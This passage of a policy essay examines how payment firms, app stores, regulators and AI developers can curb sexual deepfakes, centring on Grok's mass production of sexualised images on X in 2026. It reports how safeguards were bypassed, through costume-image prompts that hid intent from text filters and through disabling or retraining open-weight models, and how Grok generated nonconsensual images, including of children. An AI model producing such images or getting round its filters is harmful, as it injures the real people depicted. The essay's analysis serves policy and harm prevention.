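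The letter from the attorneys general looks lawful under that test. They had power over the companies and warned them about "complicity", but they threatened no penalty and began by acknowledging the companies' First Amendment rights. San Francisco's letters did threaten penalties, but under a law that a court would have to apply, which makes them closer to an ordinary warning before a lawsuit, at least for apps that break the law.

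These rulings give speakers limited protection in practice. A website owner has to find out about the pressure and then show that it caused the cut-off. The Supreme Court threw out a case about official pressure on social media companies, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), largely because the plaintiffs couldn't show that link. After the NRA's case went back to a lower court, that court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

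### Current US policy on refusing service

Federal policy has moved towards stopping banks from turning away lawful businesses. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It directed bank regulators to stop treating a customer's effect on a bank's reputation as a concern, and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business.

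The order does little for sellers of fake nudes of real people, because that business is hard to call lawful. It could help lawful adult sites and game stores, but it is aimed mainly at banks and their regulators. A bank's regulator may now tell it to ignore reputation, while its card network can still fine it under rule 5.12.7 for a lawful sale that hurts the network's brand.

### Do notice and court orders answer the objection?

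A statute can avoid the problems with Dart's letter by defining the forbidden conduct in public, requiring that the company be shown the evidence against its customer, and letting a judge decide. Existing laws do this to very different degrees.

| Measure | Who can start it | Time to act | Does a court rule first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's letter to card companies | An official | At once | No |
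| Take It Down Act removal | The person shown | 48 hours | No |
| California's notice | The person shown or a public prosecutor | 30 days | No, only if someone sues |
| UK service restriction order | Ofcom | Set by the court | Yes |

The British order almost completely resolves the objection, because a judge examines the evidence before the payment company has to act and can limit the order to what is necessary.

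California's law includes some safeguards against wrongful cutoffs. The notice must contain evidence, and companies have 30 days to act, which is long enough to check a website. But nobody has to tell the accused service, and it has no right of reply, so a cautious payment company may close the account of a lawful photo editor that someone has wrongly accused. The law reduces that risk by covering only services that mainly make sexual images, though this also excludes most face-swap apps. TechNet, a technology industry group, accepted changes that clarified what counts as a valid notice but still opposed the bill because of its notice-and-cutoff mechanism, according to the Senate committee's analysis.

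The Take It Down Act is weakest in guarding against wrongful removals. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that leaves up an unlawful one can face FTC enforcement. It gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. A platform with thousands of requests and two days to answer them will sensibly remove nearly everything. For real and fake nudes, this is probably justified, since a platform can restore a wrongly removed image but a victim can't undo a week of circulation. The danger is that people will use the request form against other material, such as news photographs or satire.

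Court orders also don't help when no official is involved. Collective Shout, a private group, was free to complain to payment companies about games on Steam and itch.io, and those companies were free to act on its complaints. To protect the developers, a law would have to regulate the payment companies' own decisions, for example by requiring them to give a merchant reasons and a chance to appeal before cutting it off.

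## Model developers as the point of control

The developer of an AI model can refuse to generate an image, whereas a payment company can only refuse to serve a merchant. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the uploaded photo, the prompt, the resulting image and the account that requested it. An ad network, app store or bank sees only part of this. But the developer sees none of it when someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere.

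### Refusals and filters

A developer can try to stop a sexual deepfake at several stages. It can remove nude pictures from the training data so that the model learns less about naked bodies, although Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still produce child abuse images after such filtering. It can train the model to refuse some requests, or use separate software to check each request before the model receives it. It can also scan finished pictures and withhold any sexual deepfakes it detects.

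A filter that checks only the words of a request can miss requests for sexualised images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied 1,526 conversations on X in which a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a sexualised image of a person and got one. About 42% of the conversations included a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body, 54% included a request for a sexualised outfit, and three quarters combined at least two kinds of change. Some users attached a picture of a costume and asked Grok to put it on the person in another picture, so the text alone looked harmless. A good filter therefore has to compare the original photo with the result and judge whether the person is real.

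There is little evidence on how often the leading tools refuse. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED report that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Gemini rejected one test request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity in a giant's hand. A few requests can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often. Measuring that requires sending the same requests to every tool, as Daffalla and colleagues did with face-swap apps.

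### Watermarks and provenance records

Developers can also mark what their models produce. A hidden watermark is a pattern in the image or sound that people don't notice but the developer's software can detect. A provenance record is a note attached to the file naming the tool that made it, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change to the note. The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and a platform may strip it when compressing an upload. A watermark survives copying better, but a platform needs a detector for each developer's mark. The lack of either mark doesn't prove that an image is real, since people who run their own models needn't mark anything.

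Marks are most useful against scam and political ads, which work better if viewers believe them. An ad network that reads the mark during review doesn't have to rely on the advertiser's declaration. But the platform also has to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated, and X had labeled none of the campaign posts with suspected AI images that Gueorguieva and colleagues read. Nobody checked how many of those files still carried a mark when they reached X.

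Marking images as AI-generated helps much less with sexual deepfakes. Grok posted its images from an account called Grok, so anyone who saw them there could tell that AI had made them, but the images still harmed the women they showed.

### Models that developers can't take back

Open-weight models leave most of these controls to the user. The safety filter that comes with a downloaded model is often a separate program that the user can switch off, and further training can undo the model's own refusals. The developer can publish a safer version but can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Similarly, after Civitai deleted models of real people, users uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

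Ding and colleagues report that people have made almost 35,000 deepfake variants of open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, most of them sexual. People are now adapting open-weight video models in the same way.

Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, but the size of the gap hardly matters for sexual deepfakes. One undressing app already had more than 95,000 users when face-swap models were still crude, and Ding and colleagues write that those less realistic images still did extreme harm. A model several years behind the best can therefore still be used to humiliate a classmate. The gap may offer more protection against scam videos, where a clumsy fake of a politician's voice could put a victim off.

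Most nudify operators don't say which models they run, so it is also unclear how much of the trade depends on closed models, which their developers could still fix.

### Grok on X

In December 2025 one group of companies controlled the model, the platform and the subscription. xAI, which makes Grok, owned X and had built the chatbot into it a year earlier. A user could reply to someone's photo, tag Grok and ask for a change, and the new image appeared publicly under the original post. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and publishing a sexual deepfake had previously taken four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. Grok on X combined these into one step. The user no longer needed an ad to find the tool, an app to run it or, at first, a card to pay for it.

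xAI released image editing for Grok on X that month. On 31 December its owner, Elon Musk, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* article, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January. In the nine days before, there had been 311,762.

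Three groups sampled the images in those weeks, and two later measurements followed.

| Period | Measured by | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| 29 December–8 January | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| 1–7 January | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
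| 13–14 January | AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Fontana and colleagues | User asked for a sexualised image of a person and got one | About 3% of image conversations |

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled that up to about three million.

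Both totals include some images that were not abusive. The Center counted images of people in swimwear, and neither group could check consent, so a joke like Musk's would be counted. But AI Forensics, a European non-profit that audits algorithms, found in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to someone else's post, so most people were evidently not asking for pictures of themselves.

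The figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days is a central estimate, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a minimum. It rests on 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end is terrible.

### What came before the fall

On 8 January (9 January in Europe), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Only the paywall clearly came before the first measured fall, because the share measured by AI Forensics was already below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

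Conger and colleagues describe the fall in the number of images as significant, and the paywall accounts for much of it. Verified users, most of whom pay for that status, made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the paywall and practically all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate while everyone else stopped, the total would have dropped by about 78%.

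The paywall is a less likely cause of the fall in the share of revealing images, since it did not change what a subscriber could ask for. For it to explain a drop from 53% to 10%, about 65% of the images made for free users would have had to be revealing, compared with 10% of those made for subscribers. I doubt the two groups differed that much. AI Forensics infers that X had added safeguards, and X may have switched them on before announcing them. The craze may also have been fading, and by then several governments were investigating.

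The 3% from February and March doesn't show a further fall, because Fontana and colleagues counted only images that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise, while AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, whatever the request. Fontana and colleagues say they can't tell whether the abuse had increased or decreased, because their data begin after both changes. They could no longer retrieve the images in 1,436 of the 51,477 conversations in which Grok had generated one. If all of those had been abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

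The most useful finding for enforcement is that nine of the 839 users accounted for a fifth of the 1,526 cases. If X had suspended each account after its first case, it would have prevented 687 of the cases (45%), unless the users came back with new accounts. Image generation was by then a paid feature, so each new account would have needed another subscription. Banks and app stores could not apply this rule because they cannot see what each subscriber typed.

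### The other ways into the same model

X's January changes covered Grok's public account on X but not Grok's own app and website, which Conger and colleagues found still made sexual images in private. Ding and colleagues add that people could use Grok's image tools there without paying. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. It does not explain how it chose them, so the finding doesn't show how common such content is across all Grok conversations.

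The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters journalists still got sexualised images from Grok after the curbs, even when they told it that the subjects had not consented. In June, WIRED still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

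A developer can in principle protect every user of a hosted model with one change. xAI made its changes separately for different ways of reaching Grok, and the most explicit images came through those it had not changed.

### What the app stores and payment companies did

In January three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, called the images "disturbing and likely illegal". Neither company removed the apps, and Apple said little in public.

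Apple had been doing more in private. On 30 January it wrote to the senators that it had found both X and Grok in violation of its rules and had demanded a plan for better moderation. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes the letter, which NBC News obtained in April. Apple rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok after further changes.

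Apple was defending itself to its critics, and the published accounts don't date each rejection, so nobody outside the companies can match its demands to xAI's announcements. Apple's first contact could have come before or after the paywall. The threat still mattered, in a way the figures from X can't show, because Apple was pressing for changes to the Grok app, which X's own announcement had left out. But Apple had leverage only over the iPhone app, and anyone could still open Grok's website.

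Even in the app, the restrictions only partly worked. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that NBC found in April that Grok was making far fewer sexualised images than in January, but that some users still got around the restrictions. NBC documented dozens of cases in a month, with women put into towels, sports bras and bunny costumes. In May, UltraViolet and its allies complained that both stores still carried Grok and X. Google may have made its own demands, but it has published nothing like Apple's letter.

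After the paywall, everyone who used Grok's account on X to make these images was paying for a subscription, which gave payment companies a new way to intervene. No card network or processor seems to have announced any action against X or xAI, though one could have acted privately, as Apple did. Acting against X would have been awkward because the subscription buys many lawful things, Mastercard's rulebook did not yet mention AI, and cutting off X would have punished every subscriber for the conduct of a few. Civitai, which lost its card processor within months of a warning, had far less bargaining power than X.

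### What regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok on 12 January, and the Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its curbs, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came after the paywall but before X announced the curbs on 14 January, so they may have hastened the curbs but can't explain the paywall.

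Europe's regulators have been slower. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Ofcom soon found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that British law limits its power over images that people make with standalone chatbots. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Ofcom narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. AI Forensics notes that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's website or app. Regulators could therefore act against the distribution platform much more easily than against the model behind it, even though the same group owned both.

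The Commission's case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle studied X's filings under the Act and found that none of the company's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for data to study Grok, as the Act allows. X refused, so they collected public posts through their own accounts.

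Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or better enforcement of the one it had. The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week the article was published. The ban at least addresses the tools as well as the platforms, and the older law was weakest on tools. But it will depend on regulators who, after ten months, had not finished a case about millions of public images.

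American authorities have mostly gone to court. In November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it misled consumers about safety and gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces, and in July it sued a user. Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the man had made sexualised images of adults and children.

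Clubic reports that SpaceX's stock market filing valued the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million. That is a large L in the blocking formula, but the estimate came months after the decisions that created the risks. In early January the immediate signal was positive, with X's head of product celebrating the highest engagement in the company's history.

### Control at the source or at distribution

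The case for control at the source is strongest where a developer hosts the model and wants to prevent abuse. The developer can block an abusive image before anyone sees it, so the victim has nothing to find or report. A filter in the model also protects people from every app that rents access to it. Prevention matters on X, where an earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues found that the company removed, within three weeks, none of the test images reported as nonconsensual nudity, but promptly removed those reported for copyright.

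The hard part is getting developers to want to prevent abuse. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, which commits it to identifying risks from nonconsensual intimate images. Yet it introduced the paywall only after the surge had become an international scandal, and the paywall cost it less than a working filter would have, because it could keep the feature and charge for it. Most developers have more to lose from a scandal than they could earn from bikini pictures, but a rule that relies on this incentive will fail with a developer that doesn't have it.

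Distributors can exert control without the developer's goodwill. Apple got changes from xAI, which answered reporters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Stores and payment companies can also act against a nudify business that runs on a downloaded model, which no model developer can do. But they lack the developer's internal information. Apple had to judge Grok by testing updates and reading complaints, while xAI could have searched its own records for the accounts responsible. And because Grok was available through X, users could reach it without going through an ad network or search engine.

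I would put the first duty on the developer when it hosts the model, with the app stores as a backstop, and reverse the order for open-weight tools. The events of January 2026 give some reason to think that controls can help even if a determined person can evade them. Open-weight models that could make these images were freely available the whole time, yet millions appeared only when making one took a single reply on X, and the number fell sharply when X began to charge. Some of the people who stopped may have moved to Grok's website, but an image made there didn't automatically appear under the victim's post.
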